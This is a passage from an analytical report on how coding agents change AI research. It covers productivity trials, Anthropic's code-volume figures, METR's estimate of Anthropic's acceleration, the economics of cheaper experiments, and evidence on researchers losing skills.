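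METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. They worked on more than 800 tasks. The results, which METR (2026) published in February, look like a modest speedup:

| Trial | Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
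| Late 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later intervals include zero, so these results alone don't establish that AI helped. METR still believes it did, and that the true gain was probably larger than the trial could measure, because developers controlled which tasks entered the trial. Between 30% and 50% of them said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

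Suppose another developer has eight ordinary tasks that each take two hours by hand and 1.8 hours with an agent, plus two tasks of the kind described above that together take 40 hours by hand and four with an agent. If the developer submits only the eight ordinary tasks, the trial would show a saving of 10%. Across all ten, the work takes 56 hours by hand and 18.4 with an agent, a saving of 67%.

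The invented numbers are extreme, and METR notes that the problem seems to affect a minority of tasks and developers. But other problems skewed the results in the same direction, including the refusals to take part and the pay cut from $150 an hour to $50, mentioned earlier. Some participants were also less likely to finish the tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none.

METR's update is clearer evidence of a larger gain in speed than of a larger gain in value. If the developer in the example would never have spent 20 hours on either big task, the agent added two finished tasks that were not worth 20 hours each, rather than saving 36 hours. METR warns that developers had begun to choose tasks that suited the agents' strengths, so the times it measured may not reflect value.

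Since a trial like this is now hard to run, METR has also tried using a language model to read transcripts of agent sessions and estimate how long a person would have needed for the same work. In a first check on only 34 samples (METR, 2026), the model's estimates were on average within a factor of two or three of people's own estimates. That is a large error when the gain being measured may itself be two- or threefold, though errors in both directions would partly cancel out over many sessions. Even perfect estimates would measure only speed, because a transcript doesn't show whether the work was needed.

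### Eight times as much code

Counts of code don't depend on anyone's impressions. Anthropic reports that its engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before coding agents. Its essay gives the earlier period as 2021–2025 in one place and 2024 in another, but this matters little because output per person was flat from 2021 to 2024. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true productivity gain.

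Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to work out what it implies about research. He starts from the Cobb–Douglas model, a standard way for economists to describe output that needs more than one input. Here the inputs are code, *C*, and everything else a researcher produces, *O*, such as ideas, interpretations and written results. If *b* is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI, the value of their research is

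*Y* = *C*ᵇ × *O*¹⁻ᵇ

Kwa sets *b* at one half, about the median of what people told him was reasonable, and assumes that AI speeds up only coding. *O* then stays the same while *C* rises eightfold, so *Y* rises by a factor of the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

The answer depends heavily on *b*. The same formula would give about 1.9x if coding had taken 30% of researchers' time and about 4.3x if it had taken 70%.

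The model's result can exceed 2x because Kwa assumes that using more code for each project is worth something, with each additional line worth less than the one before. If every project needed a fixed amount of code and coding took half of a researcher's time, an agent that coded instantly could at most double the number of projects finished, because the other half of the work would take as long as before. The amount of code could then at most double too. It rose eightfold, so Anthropic's staff must now be using far more code for each idea.

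In the data experiment, a researcher who once had time to write one script for cleaning the papers might now have an agent write eight different ones in an afternoon. Trying several is better than trying one, because the first might delete the equations. The main uncertainty in the calculation is how much the extra scripts help, which can't be determined from the line count.

Kwa also considers what happens if code and other work are harder or easier to substitute for each other than Cobb–Douglas assumes. If they are harder to substitute, people should spend a smaller share of their time coding as it gets faster, so coding must have sped up enormously for total code to rise eightfold. If they are easier to substitute, people should spend a larger share of their time coding, and a smaller speedup explains the same rise.

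| Code and other work | Speedup in coding | Share of time now spent coding | Gain in research output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to substitute | 23× | 17% | 2.75× |
| Cobb–Douglas | 8× | 50% | 2.83× |
| Easy to substitute | 4.8× | 83% | 2.91× |

The final column barely changes, partly because of a mathematical coincidence that occurs when the rise in code is close to *e*² (about 7.4). Kwa gets lower figures, from 2.33x to 2.66x, when he allows AI to speed up low-stakes code more than important code.

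All of these results depend on a line of code being worth as much as it was before AI, but agents may use more lines to do the same job. Kwa estimates the increase from METR's early-2025 trial, in which developers added about 1.83 times as many lines when they could use AI. Dividing by this leaves 8 / 1.83 ≈ 4.4 times as much code, and the square root of 4.4 is about 2.1. With the model that separates low-stakes from important code, the gain falls to between 1.84x and 2.08x.

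The 1.83 figure comes from ten developers using models that are now old. Its confidence interval runs from 1.22 to 2.57, which under the simplest model of the gain corresponds to a range from about 2.6x down to 1.8x. Kwa doubts that wordiness inflates the count by much more than a factor of two. Code per person was 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025, when AI already wrote most of it, and rose to 5.8 times the next quarter and 8 times the quarter after that. Newer models don't seem much wordier than their predecessors, so most of the later rise must have another cause.

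Kwa also assumes that researchers divide their time in whatever way produces the most research, but people may write more code because doing it with an agent is fun. The eightfold figure is a mean, so a few very prolific people could account for much of it. Anthropic says that human code review has become a bottleneck, so some of the time saved on writing code has probably gone into reading it. But AI surely speeds up some work besides coding. If it made all other work 1.3 times as fast, the estimate would rise from 2.8x to 3.2x.

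Kwa's central estimate of the gain is about 2.5x. His colleague Nate Rush finds a gain of 2x plausible for a single researcher, but thinks Kwa concludes too much from one metric. Rush argues that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of the code is nearly worthless, the real increase in code is closer to 2.5 times than to eight. Under the simplest model, that increase implies a gain of only about 1.6x. Rush is also more doubtful than Kwa about who is counted. Anthropic divides by everyone who contributed code in the past twelve months, and that group may have changed.

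Rush's figure is close to the 1.55x that Greenblatt had guessed, for similar reasons, two months before Anthropic published the eightfold figure. In 2025, Redwood Research had guessed that even if AI wrote 90% of Anthropic's code, as Anthropic claimed, engineers gained less than 2x, because so much of the extra code had little value.

Rush's objection is hard to answer without data that only Anthropic has. Someone with access could have an agent reduce samples of old and new code to the minimum that still works, then compare how much it removed from each. Until then, a gain of between 1.5x and 3x for Anthropic's technical staff in mid-2026 seems a fair estimate from the line count. Arriving at the lower half of that range requires discounting the line count heavily, though not absurdly, while the upper half assumes that AI helped with more than code.

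### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In its November 2026 assessment, METR examined how fast Anthropic's models themselves were improving. A team equal to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed staff and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. Lorica notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

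METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. METR estimates that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

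Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. One possible reason is that Anthropic had understated its earlier scores, which would make recent progress look faster than it was. Another is that Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

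The scores of unreleased internal models also affect the result, because they make it much harder to believe that Mythos was a single jump and that progress otherwise continued at its old pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that one could argue this from public models alone.

METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. It thought other factors had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, but was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. If progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have made it about 1.7 times as fast.

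Outsiders can't easily judge the 80% figure because the public report doesn't contain the reasoning behind it. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it redacted key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. It said it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR adds that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

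Chan and Huamani (2026) report in the Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR's team did not agree on everything either. One member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and METR had a colleague without that conflict review this person's work.

Despite all this, there are reasons to take the estimate seriously. METR has tended to be sceptical of large productivity claims, and its staff gave the lowest answers in its own survey. Anthropic's private view was also close to METR's. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same report, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one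 indicator in that version, and judged that the public report had understated how much progress was speeding up.

### From faster models to a researcher's output

A lab's models can improve twice as fast without each researcher producing twice as much. The lab may have hired more people or given them more processors for experiments. A researcher can also produce much more work without affecting a benchmark score, such as better explanations of why training runs failed.

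Even if AI's help to researchers were the only change, overall progress would speed up by less than progress in methods. Models improve partly because researchers find better methods and partly because labs train with more compute. Greenblatt assumes that methods normally supply about two thirds of progress and compute one third. If compute keeps growing at its usual pace, doubling the overall rate of progress requires methods to improve 2.5 times as fast, since 2/3 × 2.5 + 1/3 = 2.

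Finding better methods takes both people and experiments. If people work faster but have no more processors to run experiments on, progress on methods speeds up by less than they do. Greenblatt's rough rule estimates that speedup by raising the speedup in labour to the power of 0.55. By this rule, people would have to work about 5.3 times as fast to double overall progress.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gets a similar answer with slightly different assumptions. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. She estimates that doubling progress requires a labour speedup of four to nine times at first, and perhaps ten times by now, because researchers use up the easy ideas. She notes that Anthropic's staff informally report gains of about 12x from internal models, but such reports have been unreliable, so the agreement is weak support.

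In April, Anthropic had claimed that AI would need to help its staff about ten times as much as it did then to double overall progress. Combined with the 4x from its poll, this implies a labour speedup of around 40x. Greenblatt was very sceptical, and METR's estimate suggests he was right to be, since nothing else indicates that researchers were working 40 times as fast by October.

Greenblatt's expectations now look too low. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected overall progress to be 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast for the year. By Greenblatt's formula, a labour speedup of 1.55x would make progress only about 1.2 times as fast, but Kwa's 2.8x would make it about 1.5 times as fast, which is within METR's range. Kwa's figure is for the spring, and the models have improved since.

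The formula is much less precise when used in reverse, to estimate how much faster researchers work from how much faster progress is. If AI alone raised the rate of progress to about 1.7 times the old one, Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 implies that researchers work a little under four times as fast. But he considers exponents from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible, and that range gives estimates from about 3x to more than 11x.

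## How do cheap experiments change what researchers choose to work on?

When experiments become easier to run, researchers have reason to run some that they would once have skipped. There is fairly good evidence that this has happened at OpenAI and Anthropic. It is much less clear whether this also leads researchers to choose questions that agents can test quickly and score automatically, because hardly anyone has studied how machine-learning groups choose their topics.

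### When is an experiment worth running?

As a simple rule, an experiment is worth running when

*P* × *V* > *H* + *C*

*P* is the chance that the experiment succeeds, *V* is the value of a success, *H* is the human time the experiment takes and *C* is the cost of the compute. *V*, *H* and *C* need a common unit, such as researcher-days.

Suppose a successful experiment would be worth 20 researcher-days and the compute costs as much as half a day of a researcher's work. The researcher needs five days to write the code, run the experiment and study the result without an agent, or half a day with one.

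| | Without an agent | With an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Human time | 5 days | 0.5 days |
| Compute | 0.5 days | 0.5 days |
| Total cost | 5.5 days | 1 day |
| Chance of success needed | 27.5% | 5% |
| Compute as a share of the cost | 9% | 50% |

When experiments take less work, researchers can test ideas that are less likely to succeed or less valuable. In an invented example that illustrates what to look for in real groups, a researcher used to need better than a one-in-four chance of success to justify an experiment, and now one in twenty is enough. An experiment with a 25% chance of success used to be worth running only if a success was worth at least 22 days of work, and now four days is enough.

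Most of the extra experiments will fail. At the new threshold, 19 out of 20 do, so a group whose failure rate rises may still be choosing well. (Luck will also account for a larger share of its apparent successes.)

Thinking hard before starting an experiment also becomes less worthwhile when the experiment is short. A day of discussion is a sensible precaution before a 5.5-day experiment, but researchers could run a one-day experiment in the time they would spend discussing it.

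Agents help much less with experiments that use a lot of compute. If the compute in the example were worth ten researcher-days instead of half a day, an agent would lower the total from 15 days to 10.5, and the researcher would still need a 52.5% chance of success. So agents should increase the number of small tests far more than the number of large training runs.

The rule is crude because it counts a failed experiment as worthless, although ruling out an idea can be useful. It also assumes a fixed price for compute, which is unrealistic once everyone runs more experiments.

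### More experiments per researcher

OpenAI reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter rose through 2026 and in August reached its highest level since tracking began in January 2025. Codex use grew alongside it, which is consistent with agents making experiments easier to run. But OpenAI's compute also grew significantly over this period, which lowers *C* just as agents lower *H*. The count alone can't show how much of the rise came from agents.

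OpenAI could separate the two causes by comparing researchers who adopted agents early with those who adopted them late, over the same months and with similar access to processors. It would also help to know how the company counts experiments, since a run that crashes and is restarted three times by an agent might count as one experiment or four. The average per "active experimenter" presumably excludes anyone who ran nothing, so it could rise just because people who ran occasional experiments stopped.

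The evidence from Anthropic is older and doesn't include a count. Anthropic cites the extra experiments its pre-training team ran with Claude Code in 2025 as an example of work its teams would otherwise have lacked the time or skills to do. One researcher described running many copies of Claude at once, each exploring a different approach to the same problem. The researcher compared this to having "a million horses" instead of one faster car, and valued the breadth more than the speed.

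### Work that wouldn't have happened otherwise

In the same study, Anthropic's staff estimated that 27% of their Claude-assisted work wouldn't have happened without Claude. Since they used Claude in about 59% of their work, this implies that roughly 16% of all their work was additional, or a little less than one day a week.

That figure is only approximate. In its survey, Anthropic asked respondents what share of their work with Claude "wouldn't have happened otherwise", which it defined as work nobody would have done. Respondents again answered in 20-point bands, so if Anthropic averaged the midpoints, someone with no such work would have counted as 10%. Respondents also had to guess what their colleagues would have done, which is hard to do accurately.

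The staff's examples, which are more informative than the percentage, included scaling up projects, building interactive data dashboards, writing documentation and tests, and doing exploratory work that would not have been worth doing by hand. Some staff fixed small annoyances that they called "papercuts", such as badly structured code. Anthropic classified 8.6% of the Claude Code tasks in its transcripts as papercut fixes, ranging from terminal shortcuts to tools for visualising performance.

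Papercut fixes used to take too much time for their small benefit, even though they were almost certain to succeed. Exploratory experiments weren't worth the time either, because they would probably fail, although a success could be very valuable. Both become worthwhile when they take much less human time.

Agents can also change when people give up. One employee said Claude helped them persist with tasks they would previously have abandoned immediately. This is useful if the only obstacle was a tedious bug, but less so if the idea was bad, because difficulty used to give the researcher a reason to stop and reconsider.

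The pattern seems to have continued in June 2026, when Anthropic again named exploratory tools and long-deferred clean-up as work that wouldn't have happened without Claude. Its example of clean-up was the 800 API fixes, which would have taken an estimated four years by hand. Nobody had been willing to spend that long on them, so they were probably not worth that much of an engineer's time.

### Cadillac tasks

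METR (2026) calls a task a "Cadillac task" if a person does it only because AI has made it quick, and if it is worth much less than the time it would have taken by hand. Kwa (2026) credits the name to Tom Cunningham, who analysed such tasks with Parker Whitfill.

People's choices put limits on what a Cadillac task is worth. If a dashboard would take 40 hours to build by hand and nobody builds it, it is presumably worth less than 40 hours of other work. If someone then spends an hour getting an agent to build it, it is presumably worth more than one hour. Counting it as 39 hours saved assumes the highest value in that range.

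Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, make this precise with a demand curve, which shows how many times a person would do a task at each cost in time. When the cost falls, the gain in value is the area under the curve between the new cost and the old one. Suppose a researcher would build ten dashboards if each took less than two hours, and none if they took longer. They take 40 hours each by hand and one hour each with an agent. The time saved appears to be

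10 × (40 − 1) = 390 hours

but the area under the curve is only

10 × (2 − 1) = 10 hours

The first figure is 39 times too large. Cunningham and Whitfill point out that the overstatement has no upper limit, because there is no limit to how long the task could take by hand. This is one reason people report larger gains in speed than in value.

One of the two co-authors started building personal apps when Claude Opus 4.5 became able to produce a working one in a single attempt. Earlier tools had made this easier, but not by enough to justify the effort. Work that would have taken months now took minutes, which felt like an enormous gain. But he had built almost no personal software before, which both co-authors take as evidence that such software wasn't worth much to him.

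Kwa gives three examples from METR: a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks, a web interface for watching long agent runs, and a complete reworking of a project's statistical methods for a single sanity check. Kwa suggests that such code still has some value. Agents speed up most people there by a factor of less than 25 on these tasks. If somebody chooses to spend an hour on a tool that would have taken 25 hours by hand, the tool should be worth at least an hour of ordinary work, or 4% of those 25 hours. This assumes that people spend their time sensibly, and Kwa doubts that they always do.

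The statistical check is the most interesting of the three because it is hard to call a waste. Most such checks change nothing, and a researcher who had to spend a week on one would usually skip it. But occasionally a check shows that the main result is wrong. In the data experiment, an agent could write a second, independent program to score the benchmark answers. This would look unnecessary if the two programs agreed, but a disagreement might save the team from training a large model on the wrong data. Since agents make it so easy to produce results, some of the time they save seems well spent on checks that once looked excessive.

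### Overnight loops

In Karpathy's autoresearch, an agent repeatedly edits a small training program and keeps the changes that raise the program's score. A person writes the instructions once, so each experiment takes almost no human time.

*The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the agent carried out 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements, a success rate below 3%. If a person had spent half a day on each experiment, the series would have taken 350 working days, and nobody would have attempted it at that success rate. The experiments probably used little compute too. At five minutes each on one GPU, all 700 would take about 58 GPU-hours, a fifth of what a single run in the data experiment needs.

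When Karpathy applied all 20 changes to a larger model, it trained 11% faster. This is better evidence than the agent's own scores, because changes that had scored well by luck would probably not have helped the larger model. Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, tried the same method overnight on one of his company's models and reported a 19% improvement after 37 experiments, but he didn't describe testing the changes on another model.

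Karpathy had spent months tuning his training setup by hand before he let an agent work on it for a night. The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research* reports that the agent found adjustments he had missed, some of which interacted in ways that are hard for a person to notice. He concluded that researchers trust their intuition too much and should take themselves out of the loop wherever an objective measure exists.

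The design of an experiment loop limits what the agent can discover. Autoresearch scores each version by how many bits the model needs to encode each byte of unseen text. Garry's List points out that this measure doesn't depend on the model's vocabulary, so the agent can change the architecture and still get a fair comparison. The five-minute training limit is more restrictive, because a change that slows early training but helps after several hours will score worse. A researcher studying such changes would need a longer and more expensive loop.

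Some critics told Karpathy that he had rediscovered AutoML, a family of older methods that automatically search for good models and settings. He replied that the older searches were far weaker, because a language model can write any code and learn from its earlier experiments. Still, machine-learning researchers could automate the search for a better score long before coding agents existed, so if the field leans towards questions whose answers can be scored, agents may not have started it.

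Karpathy recommends the method broadly. He wrote that a swarm of agents can work on any measure that is reasonably efficient to evaluate, and he suggested that people consider whether their own problem fits this description. In response, researchers could look for problems that suit the method.

### Do researchers drift towards questions that agents can score?

There is a good argument that cheap experiments should change what researchers choose to work on. In the data experiment, a program can measure whether adding research papers raises the science score, but somebody has to read the model's explanations of science to tell whether they have become clearer.

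Suppose the reading takes three days and everything else costs the same as in the earlier example:

| | Cost without an agent | Cost with an agent | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the score rise? | 5.5 days | 1 day | Falls from 27.5% to 5% |
| Are the explanations clearer? | 8.5 days | 4 days | Falls from 42.5% to 20% |

Both questions become cheaper to answer, so a researcher has reason to ask more of each. But the second, which used to cost about one and a half times as much as the first, now costs four times as much. The mix of questions should therefore shift towards the score, even if nobody thinks the score has become more important.

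The way companies train agents could strengthen this effect. Willison quotes Karpathy as saying that coding models have improved so much partly because code offers explicit, verifiable rewards, which suit reinforcement learning. If agents improve fastest on work that a program can score, its cost will also keep falling fastest. Karpathy doesn't expect the gains to carry over smoothly to other areas. "Anything that feels softer is, like, worse," he says in The Decoder's article.

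Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, make a similar argument about the natural sciences. They describe the McNamara fallacy, in which an institution measures what is easy to measure and comes to treat everything else as unimportant. They also distinguish researchers who build a tool to meet a need from those who start with a powerful tool and look for problems that suit it. In their view, scientists use AI almost entirely in the second way.

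Bisht and colleagues' main example is the search for solid materials to replace the liquid in batteries. An AI system can propose materials that conduct ions well because researchers can give it a number to optimise. It doesn't decide whether conductivity is the most important problem to solve, and the real obstacle might be manufacturing the material cheaply. The example is a persuasive illustration of how a field could go wrong, but it comes from a position paper, which doesn't show that battery researchers have changed their topics because of AI.

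The closest thing to direct evidence is *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024), a large study of natural-science papers. It found that research using AI covers a narrower range of topics in every field examined. According to Bisht and colleagues, who cite a later version based on 41.3 million papers, scientists who use AI publish about three times as many papers and receive nearly five times as many citations. They also report that adopting AI shrinks the range of topics scientists study collectively by 4.63% and reduces their engagement with one another's work by 22%. The study compares this to searching "under the lamp post", with scientists moving toward questions that have plenty of data and away from more basic ones.

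This supports the idea of drift in general but provides little evidence about coding agents. The first version of the study appeared in December 2024, before the release of Claude Code, and the AI it detected was mostly used for processing data and recognising patterns. The study excluded computer science and missed any use of AI that a paper didn't mention. Scientists who already worked on data-rich topics may also have been more likely to adopt AI, which would make the tools' effect look larger than it is. The fall in the range of topics, less than 5%, is modest, especially compared with the growth in papers.

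There seems to be no comparable study of machine-learning groups since coding agents arrived. Research leaders have described changes in how they work more than changes in what they study. For example, Papailiopoulos now tests new ideas with Claude Code, but he doesn't report preferring ideas that are easy to score.

The published demonstrations lean heavily towards questions whose answers can be scored. The Berlin group's three language-model projects all measured perplexity, and Anthropic's agents worked on problems with a scoring rule or a public benchmark. But researchers testing what agents can do have good reason to pick problems where success is easy to verify, so the demonstrations don't show what the same groups study the rest of the time.

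There are also reasons to expect less drift than the argument implies. Much of the new work Anthropic's staff described, such as dashboards and exploratory tools, has no automatic score. Agents can also make it easier to create new measures. For the question about clear explanations, an agent could build a page that shows pairs of answers in random order, so that a researcher could judge fifty pairs in an hour instead of spending three days reading. And if agents take over routine tuning, researchers might use the time they save for harder questions.

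The claim that agents are changing which topics machine-learning researchers choose so far rests only on argument. It is plausible because people usually do more of what has become easier, but there is no good basis for estimating the size of the effect. Researchers could test the claim by comparing the topics of groups that adopted agents early with those of similar groups that adopted them late.

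### What becomes scarce next?

According to Anthropic, carrying out research now takes almost no human time but still requires compute, so the main question becomes which experiments are worth running. In the example at the start of this section, a researcher who did nothing else could run one experiment a week without an agent and ten with one. She would then need ten ideas a week, time to understand ten results, and ten times as much compute.

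Different agents may propose the same research ideas. Bisht and colleagues asked 12 leading models from four providers to generate hypotheses in two areas of natural science, and found that the hypotheses were similar in meaning across models. Anthropic's weak-to-strong agents also converged on similar ideas when nobody gave them different starting directions. A group that asks an agent for ten ideas may therefore get fewer than ten distinct ones, and if many groups ask the same few models, their work could become more alike. *auto-psych* (2026), which describes a system of agents that propose and test psychological theories, warns that scientists could overlook good theories because the agents were unlikely to suggest them.

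Reading time is harder to expand. An overnight run of autoresearch produces about 100 results, and a researcher who spent ten minutes on each would need nearly 17 hours to read them. She will look at the few with the best scores and ignore the rest. This gives her another reason to prefer questions with a reliable score, since she can explore only those at this rate. The same problem could spread to whole fields. *auto-psych* raises the possibility that automated research will flood an already overstretched peer-review system with papers.

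More compute is expensive, and if every researcher at a lab wants ten times as much but the lab has only twice as much, they will compete for it and the threshold will rise above 5%. If competition makes the compute for one experiment worth 2.5 researcher-days instead of half a day, for example, the chance of success needed rises to 15%, which is still well below the original 27.5%. The effect is likely to be stronger for large runs. Karpathy expects labs to have agents tune small models and promote the best ideas to larger and larger ones, but a lab that finds ten times as many promising ideas at small scale can't run ten times as many large tests.

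Faster researchers also make each processor more valuable. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses the full form of Greenblatt's rule, in which progress in software is proportional to

labour⁰·⁵⁵ × compute⁰·⁴⁵

If research labour doubles and the compute for experiments stays the same, progress becomes about 1.46 times as fast. Each additional hour of compute also contributes 1.46 times as much as before, which gives the lab a strong reason to buy more. That contribution would fall back to its old level only once the lab had doubled its compute too.

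Tadepalli argues that Anthropic had every incentive to expand its compute for experiments in this way. If it did, AI would account for less than half of the company's recent acceleration, instead of the 80% that METR estimated. The disagreement is partly about what to credit to AI, since in this account the lab buys the extra processors only because AI has made its researchers faster. It is also uncertain how soon a shortage of compute will hold researchers back. Kwa says compute is tripling every year, and Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop Anthropic's progress from accelerating further over the next year.

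OpenAI's restrictions in the summer of 2026 are a rare chance to see how researchers respond when a lab suddenly changes which compute they can use. After the shutdown on 20 July, OpenAI restored its training service with much tighter controls, and the compute used for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted to the new environment. The processors were still there, but people had to do a lot of reconfiguring before researchers could use them.

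The August restriction applied only to Astra, which researchers then had to run in more secure environments. Other models used most of the compute that Astra-class models lost. OpenAI's percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the compute in question, and that the total fell by about 2%.

The rule explains why so little compute stayed idle. When researchers can't use processors for their first choice, they give up less by using them for something else, so experiments that had not been quite good enough become worth running. OpenAI says the pattern is consistent with researchers moving some training and experiments to other models.

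One week of data from one company can't establish much more than this. Work on the other models might have been growing anyway. It is also unclear whether researchers took up different questions or asked the same ones of a different model. If a team moved a planned test of a new reward from Astra to an older model, the allocation would change but the topic would not. The July figures need similar care, because most of the Astra-class experiments between 20 July and 6 August, measured by processor allocation, tested the new safety and security measures.

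OpenAI expects compute to shift to other uses whenever a lab introduces new controls. It argues that debates about the pace of AI should also cover how labs use the compute those controls affect.

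## What happens to researchers' skills and working relationships?

A researcher who notices that an agent has halved the batch size may know to check for it because she once made a similar mistake. If agents now do the work through which people used to learn to catch such mistakes, researchers could become worse at supervising agents. Anthropic's staff raised this worry in the August 2025 interviews, and the company calls it the "paradox of supervision" because people need coding skills to supervise Claude and may lose those skills by relying on it.

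### Fading skills and new ones

Some interviewees missed learning things incidentally. One explained that a person who debugs a hard problem by hand reads a lot of documentation and code that turns out to be irrelevant, but learns how the system works along the way, whereas Claude goes straight to the problem. Another used to explore every setting of a new tool and could answer colleagues' questions about it from memory, but now has to ask AI. A third worried more about losing the ability to use AI safely for the work than about losing the ability to do the work.

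Other staff described gains. A backend engineer, who normally works on software that users don't see, built a complex user interface and said they couldn't have done it without Claude. Another said that building something, scheduling meetings and revising it used to take a couple of weeks but could now take a couple of hours with colleagues in the room. A third felt that testing ideas faster had sped up their learning in some areas. One employee agreed that their engineering skills were fading, but didn't mind because they no longer needed those skills.

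People can gain breadth and lose depth at the same time, so both kinds of account may be right. But finishing a task in a new field doesn't show that someone has learned the field. The backend engineer said "No, Claude did this - I just prompted it" when designers asked about the interface.

### What the learning experiments found

Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a randomised trial through an Anthropic fellowship programme for *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. In the trial, 52 programmers attempted two short tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once that was new to all of them. Everyone had 35 minutes, written instructions and web search. Half also had a chat assistant, based on GPT-4o, that could see their code and write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, that covered Trio's concepts, reading code and finding bugs.

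The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. Shen and Tamkin report a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The gap was about three quarters of a standard deviation (*p* = 0.01). The AI group wasn't significantly faster. Anthropic had little commercial reason to publish this result.

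The gap was widest on debugging questions. The median participant without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the AI group, and Shen and Tamkin think people learned by fixing those errors. This is plausible, but they didn't test it separately.

They also watched screen recordings and sorted most of the AI group by how people used the assistant:

| How they used AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
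|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

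These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so curious people might have learned more however they used the assistant. Still, the seven who asked only about concepts scored almost as well as the group without AI and took about as long, so people can use AI without learning much less.

Shen and Tamkin expected coding agents to reduce learning more than a chat assistant does. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a web game similar to tic-tac-toe. Half used an agent that edited their files, and half used a chatbot that gave only general snippets of up to five lines. The agent users built a better game in less time but scored much lower on questions about their own code.

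The students then had to add features without the agent. Those who had used it earlier did slightly better overall, because they started with better code. When Balepur and colleagues controlled for how well the first version worked, the agent users did worse.

Agent users who approved changes file by file averaged 78% on the comprehension questions, compared with 62% for those who let changes through automatically. Careful review seemed to help, but the careful reviewers also knew more about web programming to begin with. Their average was still lower than the chatbot group's.

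Some of these questions asked students to recognise the names of functions in their code, a skill that a supervisor doesn't need because anyone can look the names up. Agent users did worse on three of the four types of question, but not on predicting how the page would behave if part of the code changed, which is arguably the type closest to judging an agent's edit.

Trials in other subjects suggest that the effect on skills depends on whether people do the practice themselves. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial with about a thousand high-school students, in which access to a basic GPT-4 tutor raised scores on maths practice by 48% but lowered scores by 17% on a later exam taken without AI. In another trial, 968 people practised empathic communication themselves while an AI assessed and guided them, and they improved by almost one standard deviation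 on most measures.

### Do experienced researchers lose their skills?

More than half of the programmers in the Trio trial had at least seven years of experience, and the group without AI scored higher at every level of experience. So the result probably applies to a senior researcher who is learning something new, such as a training library. The trial lasted about an hour and measured only new knowledge, so it doesn't show that she would lose skills she already has.

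Existing skill also seems to protect people somewhat. In the web-game experiment, students with stronger backgrounds understood their code better even when an agent had written it. A senior engineer at Anthropic mainly used AI when they already knew what the answer should look like, an ability they said they had developed by doing software engineering "the hard way".

Karpathy, who has far more experience than those students, said in January 2026 that he was slowly losing his ability to write code by hand, according to The Decoder. He considers writing code and reviewing it separate abilities. If he is right, a researcher could lose the ability to write code and still supervise agents well.

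Evidence from medicine is less reassuring. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors who performed colonoscopies in Poland. In the three months before their clinics introduced an AI detection tool, the doctors found adenomas (growths that can become cancerous) in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of the examinations they did without the tool. Spotting an adenoma is more like reviewing code than writing it, so the skill Karpathy expects to keep may also decline.

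However, Budzyń and colleagues didn't randomise anything, and a change in patients or the season could explain some of the drop. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) concluded that beginners who had trained with AI performed better in later colonoscopies, but the study included only six people.

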